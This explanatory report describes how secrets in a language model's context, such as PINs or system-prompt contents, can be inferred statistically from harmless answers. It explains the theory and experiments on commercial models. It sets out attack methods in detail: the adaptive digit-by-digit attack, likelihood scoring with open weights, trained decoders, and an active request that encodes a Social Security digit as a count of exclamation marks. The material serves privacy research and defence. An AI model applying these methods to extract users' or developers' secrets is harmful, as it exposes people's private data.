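# How secrets in a language model's context leak through ordinary answers

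## What is an in-context secret, and how can an answer that never mentions it give it away?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it, which is called the context. The context includes the question being asked and often information that the person reading the answer should not see, such as a password, a note about someone's health, or a company's instructions for its chatbot. An *in-context secret* is private information in the context that the model should not disclose.

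A model can refuse to repeat such a secret, but the secret still affects the calculation behind every answer, even on unrelated subjects, and can change how often the model picks one word or number over another. An observer who collects enough answers can sometimes infer the secret from those frequencies. Researchers have called this effect inadvertent, involuntary or subliminal leakage, and the term *statistical leakage* covers all three.

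### From context to answer

Models read and write *tokens*, which can be whole words, fragments of words, single characters or bytes. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Numbers are also tokens, so a "2" reaches the model in the same form as the word "horse" (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025, *Deterministic or probabilistic?*).

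To produce the next token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. Because sampling is random, two people who send the same question can get different answers from the same probabilities.

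A setting called *temperature* controls how random the model's choice of each token is. The software divides every candidate's score by the temperature before converting it to a probability, so a low temperature increases the differences between candidates and a high one reduces them. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model is twice as likely to write 47 as 73, and that each number is a single token. At temperature 0.5 it is four times as likely to write 47, and at temperature 2 only about 1.4 times. At temperature zero the software always picks the top candidate, so repeating a question reveals almost nothing new. Outsiders cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, can reject a request that specifies one, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

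The *context window* is all the text the model can draw on while it writes, including the part of the answer it has already written. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* likens it to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the company trained the model on. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

The window has no internal partitions. Hidden instructions, pasted documents and the user's question form one sequence, and the model computes each new token's probabilities from the whole of it. In symbols:

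P(answer | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × P(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability of each token in the answer depends on the whole context, including the secret. If a developer replaces a 73 in the hidden instructions with a 41, the model's input changes at every step, and its probabilities generally change too, though perhaps by very little. If the developer adds an instruction never to reveal the number, the model still computes its probabilities from the number, along with the new instruction.

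Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, points out that for a fixed prompt, a model defines exactly one probability distribution over its possible answers, called its *output distribution*. Each possible secret makes the prompt slightly different, and so has its own output distribution. The observer is like a gambler who knows that the house owns a hundred dice, each loaded a little differently, and must tell from the rolls which one is being rolled.

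### Where the secrets are

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act: search files, read mail, book a meeting. Such work fills the window with material that no user typed. Everything in a request counts towards the window, as Anthropic explains, down to the descriptions of the tools the model may use. Secrets can enter by several routes:

- The system prompt holds instructions that a developer places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. It may contain commercial know-how, a credential, or an awkward fact with an order to keep quiet about it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, imagine a financial assistant whose system prompt forbids it to mention that its company is short of capital.
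- Memory files carry facts about a user from one session to the next. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, wrote one for their experiments under the name USER.md. It lists a man's name, time zone and account PIN, and ends with a note to treat all of it as confidential.
- Retrieved documents arrive through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages that bear on a question and passes them to the model along with it. The collection may be a firm's contracts or a clinic's records.
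- Tool results are whatever comes back when the agent opens a calendar or queries a database.
- Earlier turns stay in the window as a conversation goes on. On many recent Claude models they include, by default, the reasoning the model wrote before its previous answers.

So a secret that the agent reads once can stay in its context for the rest of the session, even if the agent never needed it, unless software clears or summarises the older text. For example, a request to draft a note to the landlord puts the whole memory file in the context, including the PIN.

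What an observer would want to learn depends on the kind of secret. An attacker after a PIN wants the digits. For a medical memory, it may be enough to learn that it was in the context. Fairoze and colleagues ask only whether the context contained certain personal facts, since a pregnancy, for example, is private however the entry is worded. A competitor might be satisfied with the gist of a long system prompt.

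### Two ways to give away the number 73

Suppose a developer puts the number 73 in a system prompt and tells the model to keep it secret. A user asks for the number, and the model declines. If it had written "73" or "seventy-three", or said that the secret is the twenty-first prime, that would have been *direct disclosure*. A direct disclosure states, paraphrases or plainly implies the secret, so a single one is enough to give it away.

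The user then asks for twenty random numbers between 1 and 100, and the model gives a list that doesn't include 73. This isn't suspicious, because about 82 per cent of such lists would leave out 73 if the numbers were drawn at random with repeats allowed. But the user makes the same request fifty times in all, and 73 never appears among the thousand numbers. Random draws would produce it about ten times on average, and would miss it entirely in only about one in 23,000 sets of a thousand numbers. The omission becomes suspicious only when someone compares the lists. This is statistical leakage, in which the patterns across answers carry information about a secret that none of them states or implies.

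Those odds assume that the model is equally likely to pick any number, but models are poor at picking evenly. Ansari computed the probabilities that various open models assign to each number when someone asks for a random one. The models trained to follow instructions almost never choose the first or last number in the range, and they avoid multiples of ten. For some of them, 73 is the most likely choice between 1 and 100. Coronado-Blázquez also found that 73 is among the most common choices, along with 37 and 47, and reports that such patterns persist at higher temperatures.

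So an observer learns nothing when 100 is missing, because the model wouldn't have written it anyway. A missing 73 reveals a lot if the model often writes that number, but almost nothing if it never does. A number is "oddly rare" only if the model writes it less often than it does when its context holds some other number, or none.

A secret can affect what a model writes as well as what it leaves out, although models told to protect a value do often avoid writing it. Fairoze and colleagues note that a response's length, formatting and small details of style can vary with a secret. Prose involves even more choices that the secret can influence. As Holtzman and West observe, a story requires many decisions that the request doesn't specify, such as where it takes place, what the main character's name is and what goes wrong next.

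### Why a judge that reads for meaning passes the list

Tests of how well models respect privacy usually rely on a judge, often a second language model, to decide whether an answer gives anything away. Fairoze and colleagues describe such judges as checking whether the answer repeats the secret word for word, paraphrases it or directly implies it.

One of these judges should find no fault with the list of twenty numbers, even if told that the secret is 73. By its own standard it is right, because the list doesn't mention 73, and leaving 73 out is not a hint when most truly random lists leave it out too. Reading the list more strictly would not help. The evidence comes from comparing many answers with those the same model would have given with a different secret in its context, and a judge that sees one answer at a time can't make that comparison.

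For that reason, Fairoze and colleagues argue that an auditor should train the judge on the model under test, so the judge learns the patterns in that model's answers. An attacker can do the same. The program an attacker uses to guess the secret from the model's answers is called a *decoder*, and it is often a small trained model.

### Who might be reading

Who owns the secret and who reads the answers depends on the product. In a company's chatbot, the developer owns the system prompt, and any customer may try to work it out. In a personal assistant, the secret belongs to the user, and the readers are the people who receive the emails and text messages the assistant writes. Someone who regularly corresponds with such an assistant accumulates its answers without doing anything unusual.

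Attackers differ, first, in what they ask. A *passive attacker* sends only harmless requests and reads the answers. In one attack that Fairoze and colleagues classify as passive, the attacker asks for random numbers beginning with the digits it has already guessed, so that it can examine the next digit. The request never refers to a secret. An *active attacker* builds requests that make the model encode the secret in its answer. The same researchers wrote instructions, in deliberately florid language, for a reply with as many exclamation marks as the first digit of the user's Social Security number, the nine-digit American identity number. The decoder then counts the marks. If a passive attacker succeeds, ordinary answers already carried a trace of the secret, whereas an active attacker may succeed only because the request created one.

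Second, attackers differ in what they can compute. An attacker with *black-box access* sees only generated text, not probabilities or internal states, but can still prepare by querying a commercial model that is open to any paying customer. The attacker writes a confidentiality instruction, inserts made-up secrets, collects the answers and trains a decoder on the pairs of secrets and answers before querying the assistant that holds the real secret. Fairoze and colleagues allow this preparation, which the victim never sees because the queries go to the public service. They also assume that the attacker knows how many digits the secret has and that the victim's instructions single out a particular value for protection, which a general request to be discreet would not do.

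An attacker with *open-weight access* can run the same model as the victim and compute the probability of any text under any context. This is possible when a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has a list of random integers that the victim's model wrote. The attacker inserts each candidate PIN into a copy of the system prompt and computes how probable that exact list would have been. Ranking the candidates by this probability is called *likelihood scoring*. The attacker needs the weights, a close approximation of the prompt's wording and the format of the secret, but does not need to break into the victim's machine, which still outputs only text.

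Both distinctions apply at once, so an active attacker with open weights could test its trick requests at home before sending one.

Statistical leakage of an in-context secret is easy to confuse with two other kinds of leak. The first is memorised training data, which is stored in the model's weights and can appear in a stranger's conversation. An in-context secret is in the prompt and is gone once the prompt is removed. The second is leakage through network traffic, where an eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can infer things from the size and timing of packets without reading the answer. Statistical leakage happens through the words of the answer.

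### How large is the trace?

A secret in a language model's context can influence every token the model writes, but the effect may be too small to notice. When asked for the capital of France, a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer whatever else is in its context, so even a thousand replies would reveal almost nothing about the secret. A request for random numbers leaves many answers open, so a slight influence can show up in which numbers the model picks. Recovering the secret is also far easier when it is one of ten digits than when it is one of ten thousand PINs or a billion nine-digit numbers. Much also depends on how many answers the attacker can collect and how closely the attacker can imitate the victim's prompt. The rest of this report examines when the trace in a model's ordinary answers is large enough to reconstruct the secret.

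## How is the leak measured, and how many answers does an attacker need?

The size of a leak is how much better an attacker can guess the secret after reading the model's answers than without reading them. Measuring it requires rules for what the attacker knows, what it may ask and what counts as success. Fairoze and colleagues define these rules in a game called the *predicate inference experiment*. A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether it mentions a pregnancy or whether the PIN begins with 7.

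### The guessing game

The game has two players. The challenger stands in for the deployed assistant, and the attacker tries to answer the yes-or-no question.

1. The challenger draws a model and a context at random. The attacker knows which contexts are possible and how likely each one is, but not which one the challenger drew.
2. The attacker picks a prompt from a permitted set. The challenger runs the model on that prompt with the hidden context, samples one answer and hands it over. The two repeat this k times, and the attacker may choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers.
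3. The attacker guesses yes or no.
4. The attacker wins if the guess is true of the hidden context.

Drawing the model at random accounts for the possibility that the attacker is unsure which version a company runs. If the attacker knows the version, as in the researchers' experiments with numbers, there is only one model to draw.

How much an attacker can learn depends heavily on the permitted prompts. An attacker who may only ask for a story gets much less information from the answers than one who may ask for random numbers in any format.

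To find a secret with m possible values, an attacker needs log₂ m yes-or-no questions, rounded up, which makes four for a digit and fourteen for a four-digit PIN. In practice, Fairoze and colleagues let the decoder choose among the ten digits directly instead of using yes-or-no questions. Either way, the attacker needs a finite list of candidates, so the method does not cover a secret in free text, such as a page of confidential instructions.

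### The best possible attacker

In the best strategy, the attacker practises on the public model with made-up secrets before the game. The attacker uses the replies to estimate two output distributions, one for contexts where the answer to the question is yes and one for contexts where it is no.

During the game the attacker collects k answers. It works out how probable each answer would be under "yes", multiplies those probabilities together, does the same for "no", and picks the larger product. In symbols, with b standing for yes or no, p for a prompt and r for the reply:

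L(b) = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(r_k | p_k, b)

For a four-digit PIN the attacker would compare ten thousand products instead of two.

Suppose an attacker's practice runs show that a list of twenty random numbers includes 73 in 20 per cent of cases when the context holds no secret, and in 5 per cent when 73 is the secret. The probability that ten lists in a row all lack 73 is then about 0.11 with no secret and 0.60 with the secret, so such a run is 5.6 times as likely if 73 is the secret. A run of thirty is about 170 times as likely, although each list multiplies the odds by only 1.19.

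Multiplying thousands of small probabilities is awkward for a computer, so programs add their logarithms instead. Bhardwaj and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the tokens in each list, then add the averages. This differs slightly from the pure product because it gives a list with few tokens the same weight as a list with many.

Fairoze and colleagues call their attacker optimal, which is true only if the candidates are equally likely at the start. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations*, make the same point about the keys that chips leak through their power consumption. If some PINs are more common than others, the attacker should also multiply each PIN's product by how common that PIN is.

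The product also treats the answers as independent once the predicate's value is fixed. That is reasonable when the PIN is the only thing the attacker doesn't know and each request starts a new conversation. It is less reasonable when the attacker wants to know whether a memory file mentions a pregnancy and doesn't know the rest of the file either. Every answer then reflects the same unknown file, so ten answers give the attacker less information than ten independent ones would.

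Finally, the optimal attacker needs the true distributions, but nobody can list the probability of every possible email, so a trained decoder only approximates that attacker.

An attacker needs queries both to practice and to carry out the attack. The attack on four-digit secrets that asks for numbers beginning with the digits already guessed took 200,000 practice queries, which would cost $4,994 for Claude Opus 4.6 at August 2026 list prices. The attacker then sends the victim's assistant one request per digit. Because the same decoder can be used against every user of that model, the number of answers needed from the victim is a more important limit than the one-time cost of practice.

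### Bits, advantage and channel entropy

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the attacker is before reading anything. If each possible secret s has probability p(s), the entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a secret in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A secret with m equally likely values has log₂ m bits of entropy, which is 3.32 bits for one random digit, 6.64 for two, 13.29 for four and about 29.9 for nine. People often choose 1234 or a birthday as a PIN, so a real PIN usually has less entropy than a random one and is easier to guess.

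*Mutual information* is the amount by which an answer reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after the attacker sees the answer A. An answer that halves the list of equally likely candidates carries one bit.

Because mutual information is an average, it can hide rare events. If a model recognisably reveals a four-digit PIN in one answer out of ten thousand and gives no information about it in the rest, the leak averages about 0.0013 bits per answer. Yet anyone who receives an answer containing the PIN learns all of it.

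For yes-or-no questions, Fairoze and colleagues report the decoder's *advantage*, which is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The true positive rate is how often the decoder answers yes when the context contains the fact, and the false positive rate is how often it answers yes when the context doesn't. A decoder that always answers yes scores 1 on both, so its advantage is zero.

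A decoder can have an advantage well above zero and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, a decoder might flag 64 per cent of the contexts that contain a fact and 32 per cent of those that don't, roughly the rates the researchers report for personal memories. If one user in a hundred has a particular condition, only about 2 per cent of the people the decoder flags will have it, double the rate among all users.

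For secrets that are numbers, the researchers use *channel entropy*, the decoder's remaining uncertainty about the secret. The decoder assigns a probability to each of the ten possible digits at each position. They take −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true digit, average this over secrets held back from training, and add up the averages for all positions. A decoder that spreads its probability evenly scores 3.32 bits per digit, and a perfect one scores zero. A decoder that gives high probability to wrong digits can score worse than 3.32 bits per digit.

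Channel entropy reflects the decoder's confidence as well as its accuracy. A decoder that always puts half its probability on the true digit and spreads the rest over the other nine will guess right every time, yet its channel entropy is one bit per digit. Channel entropy also depends on the decoder's skill. Apart from sampling error, a weak decoder can only make the leak look smaller than it is.

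### From bits per answer to number of answers

If each answer carries a known number of bits, how many answers does an attacker need? Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose this minimum:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

N is the number of queries, ε is the probability of failure the attacker will accept, and I is the mutual information between one answer and the target. At 0.01 bits per answer, an attacker who accepts a 5 per cent failure rate would need about 430 answers. Cutting the failure rate to 0.5 per cent raises that to about 760. Halving the information leaked per answer doubles both numbers.

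The theorem holds even if the attacker adapts each query to earlier answers, as long as the target stays the same throughout and the randomness in each answer is fresh. Here, I is the largest leak any single query can produce.

The formula can overstate the minimum number of answers an attacker needs. If the secret is a single yes or no and the model answers truthfully when asked, one answer carries one bit and leaves no error, yet the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 answers for a 1 per cent failure rate. It works better as a scaling rule for weak, noisy leaks, where each answer shifts the odds only slightly and the attacker has to accumulate evidence.

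For a secret with K equally likely values, such as a PIN, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a more suitable version from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the information available:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

This version includes the size of the secret. At 0.01 bits per answer and a 5 per cent failure rate, an attacker needs at least about 1,160 answers to recover a four-digit PIN. The derivation also assumes that, for a given secret, the answers are independent draws from the same distribution.

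Kaneko and Baldwin tested the scaling on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. They ran attacks to extract system prompts, elicit harmful answers, and recover text that a model had been trained to forget. They used a trained network to estimate the bits leaked per query, and counted the queries until each attack succeeded, up to 2,000. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the leak per query. On a logarithmic plot, the slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03, close to the predicted −1. Attacks with a fixed set of queries did not follow this pattern. An attacker needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer text, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning.

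These tests support the inverse relationship, but all three attacks tried to make the model write the forbidden text itself. A system prompt counted as stolen when the output closely matched it. No attacker in the study inferred a secret from harmless answers, so the results provide little evidence about how many bits such answers leak.

### How small leaks add up

A single answer may carry too little information to worry about, so the risk depends on what happens when someone collects many. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, prove a limit on this for a related problem. Their attacker wants dangerous knowledge, splits a forbidden question into harmless ones and pieces the replies together. The same kind of inequality holds for a secret in the context:

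total leak ≤ k × (largest leak from one answer) + (dependence between answers)

The last term covers answers that reveal nothing separately but a lot together. Suppose one answer is a random digit, and the next is the last digit of the sum of that random digit and the secret digit. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the secret, but subtracting the first from the second, and adding 10 if the result is negative, gives the secret. When the answers come from separate conversations with the same hidden context, each is drawn independently and the term is zero. Within one conversation, later answers can depend on earlier ones, so the term can matter.

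The result is an upper bound. Ten answers that each leak 0.01 bits, drawn from separate conversations, reveal at most 0.1 bits together, and less if they repeat the same clue. The total also cannot exceed the entropy of the secret, as Cheng and colleagues note for cryptographic keys.

The answer format also limits the leak. *Re-Search* (2026), which studies a questioning game between two players, shows that T answers, each with one of A possible values, carry at most T × log₂ A bits, however the questioner adapts. A one-digit reply can carry at most 3.32 bits, so an attacker needs at least four such replies to be sure of learning a random four-digit PIN. There is no guaranteed minimum leak, and an extra question may reveal nothing new.

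When the answers are independent and the distributions differ, the attacker's error shrinks quickly. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) shows that the error rate of an eavesdropper who watches repeated internet sessions falls exponentially with the number of observations. Each further batch of the same size divides the remaining error by roughly the same factor. According to the same paper, Fano's inequality sets a limit no attacker can beat but can't predict how well a real attack will do.

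### A worked example: the missing number

The following arithmetic is original to this report. It assumes an idealised model that is equally likely to write any two-digit number from 00 to 99 except the secret one, which it never writes.

Each number the model writes rules out one candidate, because the model never writes the secret. The model chooses among 99 numbers instead of the 100 it would have without a secret, so each number carries log₂(100/99), or about 0.0145 bits, of information. The attacker needs 6.64 bits to identify the secret, which takes about 460 numbers (6.64 / 0.0145), or 23 lists of twenty.

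The same calculation for other lengths shows how quickly this kind of leak fades:

| Digits in the secret | Bits needed | Bits per number written | Numbers needed, at the simple rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 22 |
| 2 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 460 |
| 4 | 13.29 | 0.00014 | 92,000 |
| 8 | 26.58 | 0.000000014 | 1.8 billion |

Adding two digits makes the secret a hundred times harder to spot by its absence and doubles the number of bits required. For a four-digit PIN, the attacker would need about 4,600 lists of twenty.

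Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every number were equally informative. In the two-digit case, the first number always eliminates a candidate, but the four-hundredth usually repeats one that has already appeared. After 460 numbers, on average about one number besides the secret has still not appeared, just by chance. An attacker who picks one of the missing numbers is right about 65 per cent of the time. Being right 95 per cent of the time takes about 680 numbers, and 99 per cent takes about 840.

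A real model would complicate the count further, because it doesn't pick numbers evenly.

### Why a missing PIN can't explain a fast recovery

Now suppose the secret is 7312 and the attacker looks only at first digits. Each digit begins 1,000 four-digit numbers, counting those that begin with 0. The model avoids only 7312, so 999 of the 9,999 numbers it may write begin with 7. The share of numbers beginning with 7 falls from 10 per cent to about 9.99 per cent, a shift of roughly 0.0001. The attacker would need about 180 million numbers for the gap between 7 and any other first digit to stand out from chance at three standard deviations.

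Under pure avoidance, the first digit is the main obstacle, because the later digits would be easier to find once the attacker knew the first ones. An attacker who knew that the PIN began with 73 could ask for four-digit numbers starting with 73. The model would then be choosing among 99 numbers instead of 9,999, so the attacker would need 460 numbers, as in the two-digit case.

Fairoze and colleagues found the opposite, that the leading digits were the easiest to recover. Their adaptive attack uses one reply of a hundred numbers for each digit. A hundred four-digit numbers from the idealised model would carry about 0.014 bits, yet the attack recovered most four-digit secrets in full against Claude Opus 4.6. So the real model must change the frequencies of many numbers at once. If it avoided every number beginning with 7, each number would carry 0.15 bits about the first digit, and the simple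 count would fall to 22 numbers.

The experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one test, their method had to tell from a single list which of four PINs was in the system prompt, or whether there was none. The request was for ten even integers, so the three PINs that were odd could not have appeared in a correct list anyway. If a PIN's only effect were to keep itself out of the list, those three PINs and the prompt with no PIN would produce identical lists, and no method could be right more than 40 per cent of the time. Theirs was right 77.2 per cent of the time on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

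An attacker still needed several lists to find an unknown PIN among all ten thousand. In a trial of twelve PINs, the correct PIN never ranked first with one to three lists. It ranked first for six of the twelve with twenty lists and for five with thirty, a difference of only one PIN. Twenty lists contain only 200 numbers, far fewer than the 92,000 that pure avoidance would require.

### When a leak is zero, and when it is too small to use

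The leak is zero only if the answers are *statistically independent* of the secret, which means that every possible answer has the same probability whichever secret is in the context. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would have to make the output distribution approximately the same for every value of the protected secret. Refusing to mention the secret doesn't achieve this. The idealised model above never mentions its secret, and the whole leak comes from that avoidance.

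A model's answers are unlikely to be exactly independent of a secret in its context, but a leak above zero may be useless in practice. If each answer leaked a millionth of a bit, an attacker would need more than thirteen million answers to learn a random four-digit PIN. Someone who exchanges a few emails a week with an assistant will never collect that many, and a company can limit how many requests a customer sends.

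Some tasks can also give the secret little effect on the answers. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for integers from 1 to 10, the model wrote nearly identical lists whichever PIN it held, and their method's accuracy fell to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The lists may still have depended on the PIN, because small differences in probability could have changed too few answers to detect. A decoder's failure is even weaker evidence of independence than near-identical lists, because the decoder may have had too little training or looked for the wrong pattern. An auditor who measures no leak has therefore shown only that a particular attacker, with a particular number of answers, couldn't find one.

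## Can hidden numbers be reconstructed from a commercial model's answers?

An attacker who can ask for long lists of random numbers can reconstruct short hidden numbers from some commercial models' answers. In April 2026, Fairoze and colleagues tested eight commercial models. They recovered every two-digit test secret on two of the models and 82 per cent of four-digit secrets on one model. These are the best results from a large search over requests and decoders, and other runs in the same paper did far worse.

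### The experiment

The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano from OpenAI, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI. All ran at temperature 1. Each model's system prompt gave it a secret code, with instructions never to reveal, hint at or encode the code and to answer other messages normally. The code was a random number of one, two, four or eight digits.

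The researchers first checked whether the models would reveal the code when asked directly. They wrote five requests, ranging from a plain question to an order to repeat the system prompt verbatim, and tried each with four secrets (3, 7, 42 and 85) on all eight models. The models refused all 160 times, and some denied having a code. This check did not cover the longer codes.

The harmless requests came from 18 templates. Six asked for many numbers of the same length as the secret, for example in a list of twenty or a five-by-six grid. Five asked for random digits or for numbers whose length was unrelated to the secret. Another five asked for text that naturally contains numbers, such as a recipe, a trivia quiz or a basketball box score. The last two were short conversations that opened with a greeting. For each model and secret length, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten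 answers per secret to each template, which comes to 180,000 answers.

Most of their decoders were copies of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. The researchers trained each copy on the victim model's answers, each followed by the words "My secret number is" and the true digits, and scored it only on how well it predicted those digits. Some versions predicted every digit directly, while others worked from left to right and used earlier guesses to help predict later digits. The researchers compared these decoders with two methods that didn't use a neural network. One always guessed the most common digit, and the other counted how often each digit appeared.

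The researchers trained the decoders on 80 per cent of the secrets, used 10 per cent for tuning and scored them on the rest. As a control, they trained identical decoders on the same answers with the secrets shuffled, so that answers matched their labels only by chance. Those decoders gained an advantage of at most 0.02, so the training method does not produce high scores when there is nothing to learn.

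### Results by length

| Digits | Strongest results | Other models | Weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% on six models | Grok 4.1 Fast 99% | GPT-5.4 nano 37% |
| 2 | 100% exact match on Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Per digit: GPT-5.4 99.5%, Sonnet 4.6 98.5%, Grok 4 94.5% | GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leak almost nothing |
| 4 | Exact match: Opus 4.6 82%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 44% | GPT-5.4 63% per digit | GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast at chance |
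| 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% per digit | First digit above 30% on seven models | GPT-5.4 nano 19% on the first digit |

The decoders were more confident on some models than on others. For two-digit secrets on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest channel entropy was 0.54 bits out of a possible 6.64, which means the decoder typically gave the true digit a probability of about 83 per cent. The lowest entropy was 2.06 bits on Opus 4.6, or about 49 per cent, and 5.21 bits on Grok 4, or about 16 per cent, even though the best decoder for Grok 4 named 94.5 per cent of digits correctly. The researchers picked the best settings for each measure separately, so a model's accuracy and entropy may come from different runs.

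For eight-digit numbers, 41 per cent accuracy per digit means the decoder got about 3.3 digits right on average, compared with 0.8 by guessing. The best decoder always got the first digit right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did so 93 per cent of the time on Flash-Lite. An attacker who knows only the first digit of an eight-digit number still has ten million candidates.

Fairoze and colleagues say that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast show no leakage when the hidden number has four or more digits. That fits Grok less well than nano, because the decoders guessed the first digit of Grok's eight-digit numbers more than 30 per cent of the time, as they did for six other models.

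### Using each digit to find the next

The 82 per cent result on Opus comes from the adaptive attack. For a secret such as 7312, it works like this:

1. The attacker asks for a hundred random four-digit numbers, and a decoder uses the answer to guess that the first digit is 7.
2. The attacker asks for a hundred four-digit numbers that start with 7. A second decoder, trained on answers to requests of this kind, guesses 3.
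3. The attacker asks for a hundred numbers that start with 73, and a third decoder guesses 1.
4. The attacker asks for a hundred numbers that start with 731, and a fourth decoder guesses 2.

Only ten four-digit numbers start with 731, so a hundred picks must include repeats. If the model picked evenly among the ten, the chance that a particular number would never appear in those hundred picks is about one in 38,000. If the model avoided its secret number, someone could therefore find the last digit by checking which of the ten was missing.

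The researchers trained a separate decoder for each position, using 50,000 secrets with one answer each. These decoders used a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers kept the test values out of the training data so the decoders could not succeed by recognising numbers from training.

On Opus, the adaptive attack recovered the exact number 82 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the best result with fixed requests. On Gemini 3.1 Pro it did worse than fixed requests, with 23 per cent against 44 per cent. The attack never revisits a guess, so a single error makes it fail. If it wrongly guesses that the first digit is 4, every later request explores only numbers that start with 4. Over four steps, a success rate of 82 per cent corresponds to about 95 per cent per step, and 23 per cent corresponds to about 69 per cent. The experiment does not show why Gemini's answers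 to the narrower requests were harder to decode.

### How far the best cases can be trusted

For each model and secret length, the reported figure is the best score across all templates, decoders and numbers of answers combined. This selection inflates weak scores. With about 100 test secrets, a decoder that guesses at random scores 10 per cent, give or take 3 points, and the best of a hundred such decoders would typically score 17 or 18 per cent. If the researchers chose the winners by their scores on the test secrets, luck could account for most of GPT-5.4 nano's 19 per cent, but not for scores of 82 or 100 per cent.

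The two-digit results have a different weakness. The perfect scores do not show that a decoder can work out a number it was not trained on. There are only a hundred two-digit numbers, so every value in the test set also appeared in training. The decoder could learn what Opus's answers look like when the secret is 42 and recognise the pattern later. Fairoze and colleagues defend this overlap as realistic because a real attacker can also train on all hundred values, which is fair for a two-digit code.

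In a later run in the same paper, with the same system prompt, the researchers kept ten two-digit values out of training and collected 1,000 answers for them from each model. The decoders got 70 per cent of digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43 per cent on Opus 4.6 and 42 per cent on GPT-5.4. On Sonnet 4.6 they got 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance, although the best case for Sonnet had been 98.5 per cent. The unfamiliar values may not explain the whole drop, since the best cases could also combine several answers about the same secret. Ten test values are also very few, and results in similar runs varied a great deal depending on which ten the researchers held out.

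The paper also reports a larger test of four-digit secrets, using fixed requests and about 993 values absent from the decoder's training data. When the prompts also contained a few other numbers, the decoder recovered the whole secret 1.4 per cent of the time on Opus and 2.3 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both rates are well above the 0.01 per cent expected from guessing, so the leak is real, but they are far below the best case for fixed requests, which was 44 per cent on both models. Overlap with the training data cannot explain this gap, because only five of the 98 values in the earlier four-digit test had occurred in training. More likely causes are the search for the best template and decoder, the chance to combine several answers, and the extra numbers in the prompt.

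With a 2 per cent success rate, an attacker who wanted one particular person's PIN would almost always fail. But if the attacker could query the assistants of a thousand people, all built on the same model, they would get about twenty PINs, though they wouldn't know for certain which guesses were right.

Testing on values left out of training can also understate the danger, because a real attacker would have no reason to leave any out. A training set of 50,000 random four-digit secrets would include more than 99 per cent of all possible values.

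### Why lists of numbers leak most

How much leaks depends as much on the request as on the model. For two-digit secrets, the templates that asked for many two-digit numbers leaked the most. The open-ended and conversational templates showed no detectable leak on any of the models, even when they asked for text full of dates and measurements.

One reason may be that a list leaves the model more choices than a single pick. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random number between 1 and 10, and it answered 7 in 97 per cent of 200 calls. If a model nearly always answers 7, a secret can do little to change the answer. Ansari likewise found that training models to follow instructions made their number choices less evenly distributed in all 15 pairs of models that could be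 compared.

When a model writes a list of numbers, its earlier picks are in the context and influence the later ones. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits one at a time. When the prompt listed all the earlier picks, the digits were fairly evenly distributed overall, although the model tended to move away from its most recent choices. A request for a hundred numbers therefore produces many besides the model's one or two favourites, and each additional number is another chance for the secret to affect the output.

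Jang and colleagues also showed that ruling out one number can change how often a model picks others. When they asked GPT-4o for a number between 1 and 100, it picked 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls. Nobody tells the model to keep a secret code out of a random list, but if the code caused a similar shift, a decoder would have much more evidence than one missing number.

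### How ordinary are the requests?

None of the requests mentions a secret, and none of the models refused them. A filter that detects attempts to extract confidential data would have no obvious reason to block a request for a hundred random numbers, because software developers make such requests for test data and teachers make them for exercises.

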